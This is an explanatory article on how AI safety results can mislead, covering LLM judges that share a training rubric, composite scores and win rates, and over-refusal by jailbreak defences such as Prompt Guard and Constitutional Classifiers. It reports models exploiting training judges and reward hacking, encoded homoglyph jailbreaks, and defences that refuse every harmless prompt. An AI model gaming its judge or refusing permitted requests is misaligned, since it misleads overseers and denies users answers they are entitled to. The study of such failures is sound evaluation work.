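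The "rubric-free" judges still had instructions that listed the first five qualities in the table and required them to rate a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. That requirement is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalises what the training had encouraged, and other instructions might have given the original model a smaller lead. On HealthBench questions, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults, these judges' overall rating fell less after training, from 4.64 to 4.41.

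The safety criteria show how such a result could become a misleading headline. Many of them require a disclaimer, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. The original model satisfied 25.6% of the safety criteria by weight, and the trained model satisfied 60.4%. The unmet share fell from 74.4% to 39.6%, so a developer could announce "47% fewer missing safety warnings". But the panel's safety rating, given without the rubrics, fell slightly.

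### "Follows the specification" and "safer"

If a developer claims only that an update makes a model follow its specification better, it is right to test the model against that specification. Suppose a hospital requires its AI assistant to recommend a doctor's visit whenever a patient mentions chest pain. The hospital wants to know how often the assistant does so, and a judge with different criteria wouldn't measure that. Training the model on the requirement first is no more suspicious than teaching nurses a procedure before checking that they follow it.

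This defence applies only to the shared rubric. The test still needs new prompts and a judge whose mistakes the model hasn't learned to exploit. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, even the claim "follows the rubric better" would have been exaggerated, because the panel applied the same rubric and disagreed.

Calling a model "safer" claims more than that it follows the specification, because it assumes that following the specification reduces harm. That assumption fails if the specification omits an important harm, or if the model can satisfy it with a stock phrase. The issue arises in any safety training based on written rules, such as Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 and which guides training with a fixed set of principles. A judge that uses those principles can measure how well the model follows them, but finding out whether the principles are good enough requires other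 evidence.

OpenAI's October 2025 update to ChatGPT included results from automated tests and ratings by clinicians. The automated tests used the same guides as the training, so they are evidence of how well the model follows those guides. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence that the responses improved, because the clinicians used their own judgment.

*LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI judges, describes another safety study, in which researchers trained a model for safety on feedback from a language model. They then had people assess how harmless the trained model was, and measured how often people preferred its responses. Training and testing may still have used the same idea of "harmless", but a model that had learned to exploit the feedback model's mistakes would have scored well only if its responses also misled people.

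### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps to remove | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from another family, same rubric | The training judge's particular mistakes and its self-preference | Gaps in the rubric, and mistakes that AI judges share |
| Held-out rubric | Gains limited to the training criteria | Gaps that both rubrics have |
| Judge without the rubric | Gaps in the rubric | The judge's own tastes |
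| Blinded experts | Mistakes that AI judges share | Disagreement between experts, and gaps in any rubric they use |
| Outcome measure | Reliance on opinions about the response | Harms that the outcome doesn't include |

A judge from another model family is the cheapest of these remedies, but it can still be expensive. Yang and colleagues' independent judge cost at least 20 times as much per word as their training judge, so they could afford it only for periodic tests. Using judges from several families reduces self-preference further, but Pombal and colleagues found that some remains.

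An AI judge used for evaluation may also reward the bad habits a model learned in training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a training judge add 0.5 to the reward whenever a response praised itself. In one experiment, the resulting model scored 23.7 on a strict test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without this flaw. But it scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5, on Arena-Hard, where a language model chooses between pairs of responses. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge also rewarded the habits the model had learned, but the two tests use different questions, so that explanation isn't established.

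Held-out rubrics can have the same weakness as the originals. Training with the strong judge raised Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model from about 0.21 to 0.31 on HealthBench, but judges without rubrics rated its responses to the same questions slightly worse overall. HealthBench also gives most of its weight (76%) to criteria that reward responses for including things. A better held-out rubric would come from people who had not seen the first one and were asked to describe bad responses.

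To check whether their AI judges applied rubrics correctly, Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject, using a score out of 100 that weights passes and fails equally. The three panel members scored 79–81 and the strong training judge scored 80, so the panel, though more independent, was not clearly closer to the experts. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The comparison used other rubrics and responses from older models, so it might have missed mistakes that appear only after training.

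Blinding experts to which version wrote a response prevents them from favouring the new version just because it is new. Blinding works less well when the difference between versions is obvious. An expert who reads a few hundred pairs in which one version's response is always nearly three times as long will soon guess which version wrote it.

An outcome measure doesn't depend on a judge's scoring. In a prompt injection test, for example, researchers can check whether the agent sent the stolen file. Liu and colleagues tested their method on HealthBench and on multiple-choice science questions with known answers. It beat the best single training judge by 2.5 points on HealthBench but by only 0.6 points on the science questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two tests cover different subjects, so the gap may have nothing to do with the shared judge.

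An outcome measure is not an independent check if it is also part of the reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to rewrite search queries, partly by rewarding it for finding the right documents. The paper's results show how often the model finds those documents. This is a fair test of a search tool, but weak evidence of whether the people searching got what they needed.

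Applying two remedies to the same saved responses can help locate a problem. Suppose the fictional team measured the 80% fall in harmful responses with the same judge and rubric it had used in training. A judge from another model family, using the same rubric, finds a fall of 60%. Blinded experts working without the rubric find a fall of 30%. If the team has corrected for each judge's ordinary errors, the gap between 80% and 60% suggests that the model learned to exploit its training judge, and the gap between 60% and 30% suggests that the rubric leaves out something the experts care about. The team could then claim a 60% fall in violations of its rubric and a 30% fall in responses that experts consider harmful.

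## Merging several criteria into one preference or score

Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the original medical model to the trained one, and the panel's separate ratings for each quality helped explain why. A win rate alone doesn't provide that explanation, because when a judge only picks the better response overall, readers can't see how it weighed harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty and style.

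A developer can also merge criteria openly by choosing weights and combining several measures into one composite score. Either way, a gain in one quality can hide a loss of safety.

### What a 60% win rate can hide

In another invented test, the fictional team asks a judge to compare its new version with the old one on 1,000 prompts:

| Prompts | Number | New version preferred | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
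| Ordinary | 800 | 520 | 65% |
| Risky | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

The team can correctly report that the judge preferred the new version 60% of the time, but the new version lost most of the comparisons on risky prompts, where safety matters. The overall win rate also depends on the mix of prompts. It would be 52.5% if half the prompts were risky, and 50% if 60% were risky. In a sample of everyday traffic with one risky prompt in 1,000, the new version could lose every risky comparison and still win 64.9% of comparisons overall.

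Reporting the two groups separately helps, but even the 40% is ambiguous. The new version may have given dangerous instructions that the old one withheld. Or both versions may have refused all 200 risky prompts, and the judge preferred the old version's wording. The team would need to label harm separately to know which happened.

A preference also compares two responses with each other, not with any standard. If both versions are asked for a phishing email, the old one might write a polished email and the new one a clumsy one. A judge who cares about harm will prefer the clumsy email, although both versions complied. If this happened on every risky prompt, the new version would have a 100% win rate even though its attack success rate was still 100%.

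Ties are another problem, because two versions that both refuse often do so in much the same way. Medical researchers also get ties when they compare patients in pairs. *Win statistics applied to registry-based randomized clinical trials* (Rylance, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed five heart trials by comparing every treated patient with every control patient. The patient with the better outcome wins, and the pair ties if neither had any of the listed events.

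In a trial of flu vaccination after a heart attack, 88% of pairs tied. The win ratio, which is wins divided by losses, was 1.40. The win odds, which count each tie as half a win and half a loss, were only 1.04. Together these figures imply about 7 wins, 5 losses and 88 ties in every 100 pairs, which an AI developer could turn into three different win rates:

- leaving out ties: 7 / 12 = 58%
- splitting ties equally: (7 + 44) / 100 = 51%
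- counting only outright wins: 7 / 100 = 7%

The 58% fairly shows which version is better when the judge sees a difference, but not how often the judge sees one, so the developer should publish wins, losses and ties. *Hierarchical composite outcomes in acute ischaemic stroke with large infarct* reports all three for a procedure that removes blood clots. Treated patients won 60.4% of 16,000 comparisons, lost 37.6% and tied in 2.0%. The paper also attributes most of the advantage to better survival, which accounted for 15.7 points of the 22.8-point gap between wins and losses.

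### Judges who disagree about "safe"

An overall preference is even harder to interpret if judges have different ideas of what safety is. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested for such differences in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They had GPT-4o-mini respond to 300 requests for automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and to 56 requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. Six language models then judged every response on six criteria by answering separate yes-or-no questions.

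The researchers measured agreement between the judges in two ways. One was the percentage of matching labels. The other was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. These are the results in English:

| Criterion | Regulated advice: matching labels | Alpha | Violence and crime: matching labels | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
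| Is the response safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Does it explain the decision? | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Does it consider cultural cues? | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

On regulated advice, the judges' safety labels matched 74% of the time, yet alpha was slightly below zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 probably accounts for much of this. It labelled most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges were far more lenient. If five judges label every response safe and a sixth labels every response unsafe, 10 of the 15 pairs of judges always agree, which gives 67% agreement even though no judge has distinguished one response from another.

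Translation into five other languages didn't help, and alpha for the safety of regulated advice stayed between −0.04 and −0.01. Individual judges were sometimes inconsistent too. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled one response unsafe in Hindi because it lacked warnings, but safe in the original English, which also lacked them. In several cases, Gemini mentioned a safety problem under "helpfulness" or "warnings" and still labelled the response safe.

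Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so they couldn't establish which judge was right, and all the responses came from one model. Haiku's strictness might suit a bank that forbids its chatbot to give investment advice. But a developer who asked Haiku which of two investment assistants was better overall might get the opposite answer from another judge, and couldn't tell from either verdict that the judges disagreed about whether to give advice at all.

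### Choosing the weights openly

Explicit weights at least let readers see the trade-off. Suppose that system A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while system B refuses 93% and answers 95%. If refusal has weight w, then:

- A's score = 99w + 70(1 − w) = 70 + 29w
- B's score = 93w + 95(1 − w) = 95 − 2w

A leads only if 31w is greater than 25, which means a weight above about 0.81:

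| Weight on refusal | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 84.5 | 94.0 |
| 0.75 | 91.8 | 93.5 |
| 0.90 | 96.1 | 93.2 |

On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index, which combines the same two rates. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the index's five evaluations. Four draw on public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether refusals withstand common attack techniques.

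The score is a "refusal-weighted mean" of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers. Artificial Analysis argues that an index of refusals alone would give the highest score to a model that refused everything. It gives refusals more weight because of the harms covered, which include cyberattacks, threats to child safety, and chemical and biological weapons. It chose these harms because almost everyone condemns them and they have no legitimate use.

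"Refusal-weighted" means only that the weight on refusals is above 0.5, so either A or B could score higher. Readers need the exact weight to know how many lost answers one more refusal offsets in the index.

A high weight also brings back some of the problem that the harmless requests are there to solve. In an ordinary weighted average, a model that refuses everything scores 100w. With a weight of 0.81 it would get 81 points, narrowly beating a model that refuses 78% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones (80.3). A weighted harmonic mean would avoid this, because it falls to zero when either rate does:

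score = 1 / (w / refusal rate + (1 − w) / answer rate)

With this formula, A would need a refusal weight above about 0.85 to beat B. The ranking therefore depends on the type of mean as well as the weight.

Another way to discourage blanket refusals is to match the harmful and harmless requests by subject. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) introduces 500 adversarial prompts written by experts, and Scale Labs says each has a corresponding harmless prompt. A model that refuses everything on a subject will then do badly on the harmless half.

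Artificial Analysis's "Safety Index" is narrower than its name suggests. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where Artificial Analysis considers the right response a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where context plays a large role. These omissions probably make the labels more reliable, since the judges in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study agreed much better on overtly harmful subjects. But a company worried about private data would learn little from the ranking. Artificial Analysis also tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and open models without safety classifiers, to simulate how a motivated attacker could use each, so a company that plans to run an open model behind a filter needs a different comparison.

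Even an exact weight doesn't show how much a component affects the ranking, because the effect also depends on how much the models' scores vary. Suppose a score gives refusing harmful requests a weight of 0.8 and answering harmless ones a weight of 0.2. If every model refuses between 97% and 99% of harmful requests but answers between 65% and 95% of harmless ones, refusals can separate two models by at most 1.6 points, while answers to harmless requests can separate them by up to 6.

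For the same reason, a test on which nearly every model does well has little influence. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the safety test WildGuardTest from another of its composites, the Decision Index, because the test had "high saturation". The company published all six weights for the new version, from 30% for a test of document processing to 10% for the smallest component. The top three models scored 73, 73 and 72 points, and readers can use the weights to check whether a small change would alter their order.

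Weighting every dimension equally is also a choice. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an overall grade that gives each dimension the same weight, so a ten-point gain in one cancels a ten-point loss in any other. An average can also hide a subject on which most models do badly. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the models' mean safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, but the mean across models was 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation.

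### Deaths and minor outcomes in medical trials

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. Many trials use a composite endpoint, which counts a patient as having an event if any of several outcomes occurs, such as death, a heart attack or a repeat operation. This produces more events, so the trial can enrol fewer patients. The researchers don't choose any weights, but the most common outcomes have the most influence on the result.

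In 2007, Ferreira-González, Busse and colleagues, in *Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials*, reviewed 114 heart trials. Cardiologists and other doctors sorted the outcomes into five levels of importance to patients. In 46 trials that mixed outcomes of very different importance and reported enough detail, the treatments looked better as the less important outcomes came in:

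| Outcomes counted | Median event rate in control group | Median relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal and critical | 2.5% | 13% |
| Adding major outcomes | 8.7% | 17% |
| Adding moderate and minor outcomes | 21.7% | 24% |

Of the 46 composites, 27 showed a statistically significant effect. Only seven did when the reviewers left out the moderate and minor outcomes.

One trial tested radiation in 120 patients whose bypass grafts had narrowed again. The treatment reduced a composite of cardiac death, heart attack and repeat procedures from 43 events to 22. But deaths and heart attacks fell only from 6 to 5, and the other 20 avoided events were repeat procedures. In another trial, the drug irbesartan reduced a composite of kidney damage and death by 24% compared with a rival drug, but deaths were 5% more common with irbesartan. Chance could easily explain that increase, but the trial provides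 no evidence that irbesartan saved lives.

In *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials*, Cordoba, Schwartz and colleagues checked how researchers described such results in 40 trials published in 2008. Sixteen trials had a statistically significant effect on the composite but not on its most important component, usually death. In 11 of those 16, the abstract's conclusion wrongly implied that the effect covered that component too.

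Composites can understate a benefit as well as exaggerate it. Bellos, Marinaki and Benetou (2026), in *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials*, compared 38 composites from eight kidney trials with their most serious components. In one trial, the drug cut the rate of kidney disease progression or cardiovascular death by 28%. The estimated cut in cardiovascular death alone was 16%, but there were so few deaths that the true effect could have been anything from a 40% fall to a 19% rise. In another trial, the composite fell by 24% and cardiovascular deaths by 29%, so the composite understated the benefit. Most of the estimates were too imprecise to establish bias in either direction. Composites agreed best with the most serious outcome when that outcome made up at least half of the composite's events.

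An AI developer can create the same problem by counting missing warnings and dangerous instructions as one kind of failure. In this invented test of 1,000 risky conversations, no conversation contains both:

| Failure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Missing warning | 190 | 90 |
| Dangerous instructions | 10 | 12 |
| Any unsafe response | 200 | 102 |

The developer could announce 49% fewer unsafe responses, although the number with dangerous instructions rose by 20%.

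Ranking outcomes by severity is an alternative to adding them up. *Win ratio analysis for the 1-year composite endpoint* explains the method, which compares two patients on the most serious outcome and considers the next most serious only if they tie. An AI judge could likewise prefer the less harmful response and consider helpfulness only when the two are equally harmless.

The most serious outcome may still contribute little to the combined result. In *The efficacy of finerenone on hierarchical composite endpoint analysed using win statistics*, patients taking a heart failure drug won 2.6 percentage points more comparisons than they lost. Cardiovascular deaths accounted for 0.6 points, hospital admissions for 1.3 and urgent visits for 0.7. A strict ranking also suits some AI products poorly, because a refusal would beat any useful answer that carried any risk.

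### Setting weights from costs

A composite is justified when someone has to make a single decision and has fixed the weights beforehand from stated costs. Consider an operator choosing between systems A and B for a service with a million requests a month, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. If the test results hold for its users, it can expect:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 10 | 70 |
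| Harmless requests refused | 299,700 | 49,950 |

System A prevents 60 harmful responses but adds 249,750 refusals, or about 4,160 for each harmful response prevented. The operator should choose A only if it considers one harmful response worse than that many refusals. That may be reasonable if the responses could help someone build a biological weapon, but it is hardly reasonable if they are offensive jokes. If one request in ten were harmful, the ratio would fall to about 38 refusals for each harmful response prevented. The right weight therefore depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage they do, and two operators can reasonably choose different systems from the same results.

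Fixing the weights in advance matters because a developer who has seen the results can choose whichever weights make its own system win. In four of the medical trials that Cordoba and colleagues reviewed, the researchers created the composite afterwards. In three of those, the originally planned composite was not statistically significant, but the new one was. By contrast, in the trial in *Win ratio analysis for the 1-year composite endpoint*, ten physicians agreed on the order of outcomes before anyone analysed the one-year results.

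A developer who publishes a composite score should also publish its weights and the result for every component. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* recommends analyzing the components separately because a composite can hide harm. A sedating drug, for example, might relieve pain and improve sleep while making it harder for patients to function.

Sometimes separate results are enough without a combined score. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon on chemical misuse, 6.2% on biological misuse and 8.0% on reward hacking. The first two are the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds, and the third is the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task. Their average, 6.6%, would not be the rate of either successful attacks or cheating.

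A developer that ranks systems by a composite score should also test whether the ranking changes under other reasonable weights. *REACT SHOCK trial protocol and analysis plan* describes a similar check for a medical trial, a planned second analysis with the outcomes in a different order. If one system is better on every component, it ranks first under any positive weights. Otherwise, the developer can report the weight at which the lead changes. For A and B, it could write that B scores higher unless refusals receive more than 81% of the weight.

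## The cost left out: refusing harmless requests

The operator choosing between systems A and B could weigh prevented harm against lost answers because it had both rates. Many safety results give only the rate for harmful requests. That rate doesn't show whether a model can recognise harm because, as OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* points out, "a model can be safe if it refuses everything".

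### Two defences with perfect scores

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed jailbreak attacks and defences, and tested 16 of the defences on two small open models. One test set, XSTest, contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Two defences, Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, cut attack success to 0% on both models, but they also refused all 250 harmless prompts.

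A developer could correctly announce "100% fewer harmful responses" for either defence. But the undefended models complied with only 2.5% and 3.7% of the harmful prompts, so each defence lowered that rate by less than four percentage points while also eliminating every useful answer.

XSTest's harmful prompts are not jailbreaks, so Mia and colleagues also tried nine jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are some of the results, with over-refusal measured on XSTest:

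| Defence | Average jailbreak success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.7% | 33.2% |
| JBShield | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Robust Aligned | 6.7% | 100% |

SafeProbing and Robust Aligned look almost equally good on jailbreak success alone. But SafeProbing refused slightly fewer harmless prompts than the undefended model did, while Robust Aligned refused them all. Despite this strictness, Robust Aligned let through 24% of the attacks from one jailbreak method, CodeChameleon. Both extreme defences might be less strict with other settings, so these results describe the versions tested.

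### Adding harmless requests to an attack test

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found a similar problem in tests of encoded attacks, which disguise a request by changing its characters. One way is to replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, called homoglyphs. Researchers usually encode only harmful requests and report how often the model refuses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also encoded 100 harmless requests on the same themes as their 100 harmful ones, and calculated what they call the harm gap:

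harm gap = refusal rate for harmful requests − refusal rate for harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has a harm gap of zero, and so does one that refuses nothing. These are the refusal rates for four small open models:

| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Encoded: harmful | Encoded: harmless | Encoded harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
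| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% | 61 points |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% | 45 points |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% | 28 points |

Llama would rank first on a test with only encoded harmful requests, although it refused harmless requests just as often. The encoding would also appear to make Mistral much safer, because its refusal rate for harmful requests rises from 38% to 91%. But its refusal rate for harmless requests rises even more, from 1% to 63%.

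The refusals can come from the instructions around the encoded text rather than from the encoding itself. These attacks tell the model that the text is encoded and ask it to work with the encoding. When the researchers put unencoded text inside the same instructions, Llama refused 83% of harmless requests, while Qwen refused 12%, about as many as without the instructions. Llama was therefore reacting mostly to the instructions, and Qwen to the altered characters. Llama's result also depends on the encoding. Its harm gap was 18 points with mathematical bold letters instead of homoglyphs.

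Testing harmless requests can also reveal an improvement that testing only harmful ones misses. Tülu 3's developers released versions of the model from three successive training stages. Between the first and last stages, refusals of homoglyph-encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change that was not statistically significant. Refusals of encoded harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the harm gap more than doubled, from 20 to 46 points. Someone who tested only harmful requests would have concluded that the later training did nothing or did slight damage.

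The study covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Refusing all text written in lookalike letters may be sensible, since few honest users send it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues take no position on that. But even if blanket refusal is the right policy, a 99% refusal rate is no evidence that the model recognised the harm.

### Choosing the harmless requests

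The over-refusal rate depends heavily on which harmless requests the tester sends. There are several common sources:

| Benign test set | What it is good for |
|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmarks, such as maths and programming questions | Finding out whether a defence disrupts everyday tasks |
| XSTest and OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones | Testing whether alarming words trigger refusals |
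| Harmless requests matched by theme to the harmful ones | Checking whether refusals follow harm or merely the subject |
| A sample of real traffic | Estimating how often users will meet a refusal |

A defence can cause few refusals on one of these and many on another. *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on LLaDA-8B, an open model. On ordinary science, maths and programming questions, the model refused 0.9% of the time with the Self-Reminder defence and 0.2% with RPO. A developer could advertise either as having "under 1% over-refusal". On XSTest, the rates were 20.6% and 28.3%, compared with 12.2% for the undefended model, so the defences added 8 and 16 percentage points. Maths problems don't reveal this over-refusal because they contain nothing that a filter would mistake for a threat. The paper's own method, ReFuse, also stayed under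 1% on the ordinary questions and added 3 points on XSTest.

The refusal rate also depends on the model. In Mia and colleagues' tests, one model refused 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts with Self-Reminder, and the other refused 22%.

Even two sets of sensitive-looking requests can give very different estimates of how much a defence increases refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven defences on an older open model, Vicuna-7B. One was a refusal-priming prompt, a system prompt that makes the model more likely to refuse. It raised the refusal rate from 8% to 39% on 100 matched harmless requests (31 points) and from 16% to 86% on 400 requests from OR-Bench (70 points).

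Choosing a filter's threshold using easy requests causes the same problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested a detector that reads the model's internal activations. They set it to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, and at that threshold it blocked 26% of the matched harmless requests. A reported false positive rate of 1% would have been accurate only for requests similar to the general instructions.

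False refusals can also grow when a developer stacks defences. When the seven defences were used one at a time, 60 of the 100 matched requests were refused by at least one of them. Used together, the defences refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone, and they refused 398 of 400 requests on OR-Bench. Attack success was 2% with all seven, compared with 3% for the best single defence, a guard model that refused only 26 of the matched requests. Chance could explain that one-point difference. A different attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, so extra layers may help more against other attackers.

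*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences on six open models and found consistently more over-refusal on XSTest than on 1,000 ordinary user requests. An XSTest score is therefore not an estimate of how often a product will refuse its users' harmless requests.

### False refusals per harmful message blocked

A tiny rise in over-refusal can affect many people, because nearly all messages are harmless. Suppose that 100 of a million messages are harmful. A new filter blocks 95 of them, and refusals of harmless messages rise by 0.4 percentage points:

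- harmful messages blocked: 95
- new false refusals: 999,900 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000
- false refusals per harmful message blocked: 4,000 / 95 ≈ 42

Only about 2% of the messages that the filter newly stops are harmful (95 of 4,095). If the model would have refused 14 of those 95 anyway, the filter adds only 81 useful blocks, and the number of false refusals per useful block rises to about 49.

As in the choice between A and B, the price depends on how common harmful messages are, known as the base rate:

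| Harmful messages per million | Blocked at 95% | New false refusals | False refusals per harmful message blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 4,000 | 4,200 |
| 100 | 95 | 4,000 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 3,960 | 0.4 |

A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests hides this problem. On 1,000 of each, the same filter would block 950 harmful requests and only four harmless ones.

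Whether 42 false refusals are worth it depends on the harm prevented. If each false refusal takes someone a minute to rephrase, users lose 42 minutes in total, and even a small reduction in the chance of a nerve agent attack is worth that. The lost time is harder to justify for phishing emails, since a scammer who is refused can write the email without help. A false refusal can also be dangerous, for example when a parent asks which household chemicals are poisonous because a child has just swallowed one.

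False refusals are also unlikely to be spread evenly across users. If 10,000 of the million messages are about chemistry and all 4,000 false refusals are among them, the overall rise is still 0.4 points, but people asking about chemistry lose 40% of their answers. Developers should therefore report over-refusal separately for the subjects closest to the harm a filter targets.

### The costs of Constitutional Classifiers

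Anthropic's research on filters against weapons-related requests shows how a developer can report these costs beside the benefit. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier to check the user's message and another to check the model's response as it appears. They generated the training examples from a "constitution", here a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For classifiers aimed at chemical weapons, the paper reports:

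- jailbreak success fell from 86% to under 5% in automated tests
- refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations
- the computing cost of running the model rose by 23.7%

The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations. According to the paper, the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so the average across all traffic understates the effect on some users.

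Sharma and colleagues also describe more than 3,000 hours of red teaming, in which people tried to break the system. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. But the red teamers attacked an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The researchers later replayed a sample of the red teamers' prompts against improved classifiers, which blocked more of them while refusing about 1.7% of traffic. They caution that the red teamers had not adapted their attacks to this version.

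Both the paper and the company's summary, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), distinguish the prototype from the later version, but a reader who remembers only "thousands of hours of red teaming" and "0.38%" will combine the prototype's robustness with the later version's increase in refusals. The summary also reports "a 0.38% increase in refusal rates", without the paper's word "absolute". Read as a relative increase, that would raise a refusal rate of 2% to only 2.008%. Anthropic has since written that a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

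In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported attack resistance, refusals and computing cost for four systems. They counted an attack as a serious jailbreak if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer:

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
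|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads message and response together | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final version saves computation by running a very lightweight detector on all traffic and sending only the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger classifier. The final version's jailbreak rate is based on one success in about 198,000 attempts, so the true rate is uncertain.

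The improvement in refusals depends on which system the final version is compared with. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, a fall of 87%. The final version refuses 32% less often than the previous generation in their own table. It refuses 39% more often than the two-classifier system in the third row, but needs much less computation. The 2025 figure also measures the increase in refusals, whereas the 0.05% is the share of traffic that the classifiers refuse.

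The 0.05% probably includes some correct refusals, so it is an upper limit on the classifiers' rate of false refusals. In the example with a million messages, the final version would refuse 500. If 95 of those were harmful, there would be 405 false refusals, or about four for each harmful message blocked.

### Slower and poorer answers

A defence can let a harmless request through and still make the answer worse. In Mia and colleagues' tests on Qwen3.5-4B, the Paraphrase defence raised over-refusal on XSTest from 2.4% to 18.8% and cut the average rating for response quality from 67% to 29%. The extra refusals alone can't explain a drop that large. Another defence, SmoothLLM, increased the average response time from 72 to 825 seconds.

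Refusals can make a defence look efficient. Prompt Guard never answered anything, so it used only 139 tokens (words or pieces of words) per prompt, compared with 2,286 for the undefended model. Developers should compare speed and cost on requests that both systems answered.

The defences that block the most harm may also do the most damage to a model's usefulness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that Self-Defend, which asks the model to examine a request before answering, stopped unsafe requests most effectively overall. But it also substantially reduced accuracy on a test of professional and academic knowledge, and on one model it led to refusals of more than half of XSTest's harmless prompts. A simple filter for unnatural-looking text largely preserved accuracy but stopped few unsafe requests.

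### Debatable requests and partial answers

Some refusals of supposedly harmless requests are defensible. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe XSTest's safe prompts as more ambiguous than ordinary requests, and careful people may disagree about whether a model should answer one. If 10 of the 200 requests in a benign test set are debatable, a model that refuses only those 10 has the same 5% over-refusal rate as a model that refuses only 10 requests for recipes.

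Because some of the requests are debatable, researchers have good reason not to treat 0% as the ideal over-refusal rate or make much of small differences. A defence that refuses all 250 prompts still refuses too much. Researchers can ask several people to label each request, then report the over-refusal rate with and without the requests the labellers disagree about.

The over-refusal rate depends on whether partial answers count as refusals. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 harmless requests fully, answers 15 partially and refuses five. Its over-refusal rate is 5% if only full refusals count and 20% if partial answers count too. Mia and colleagues count both as refusals, while Zhang, Chen and colleagues also report them separately, so readers can apply either definition.

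OpenAI now trains models to give partial answers deliberately. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which the company introduced with GPT-5. Earlier training taught models to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. Safe-completion training instead rewards the most helpful response that stays within the safety policy. Two models score each response from 0 to 1, and the training multiplies the scores:

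reward = helpfulness × safety

With invented scores for a request that could serve good or bad ends, this gives:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational details | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
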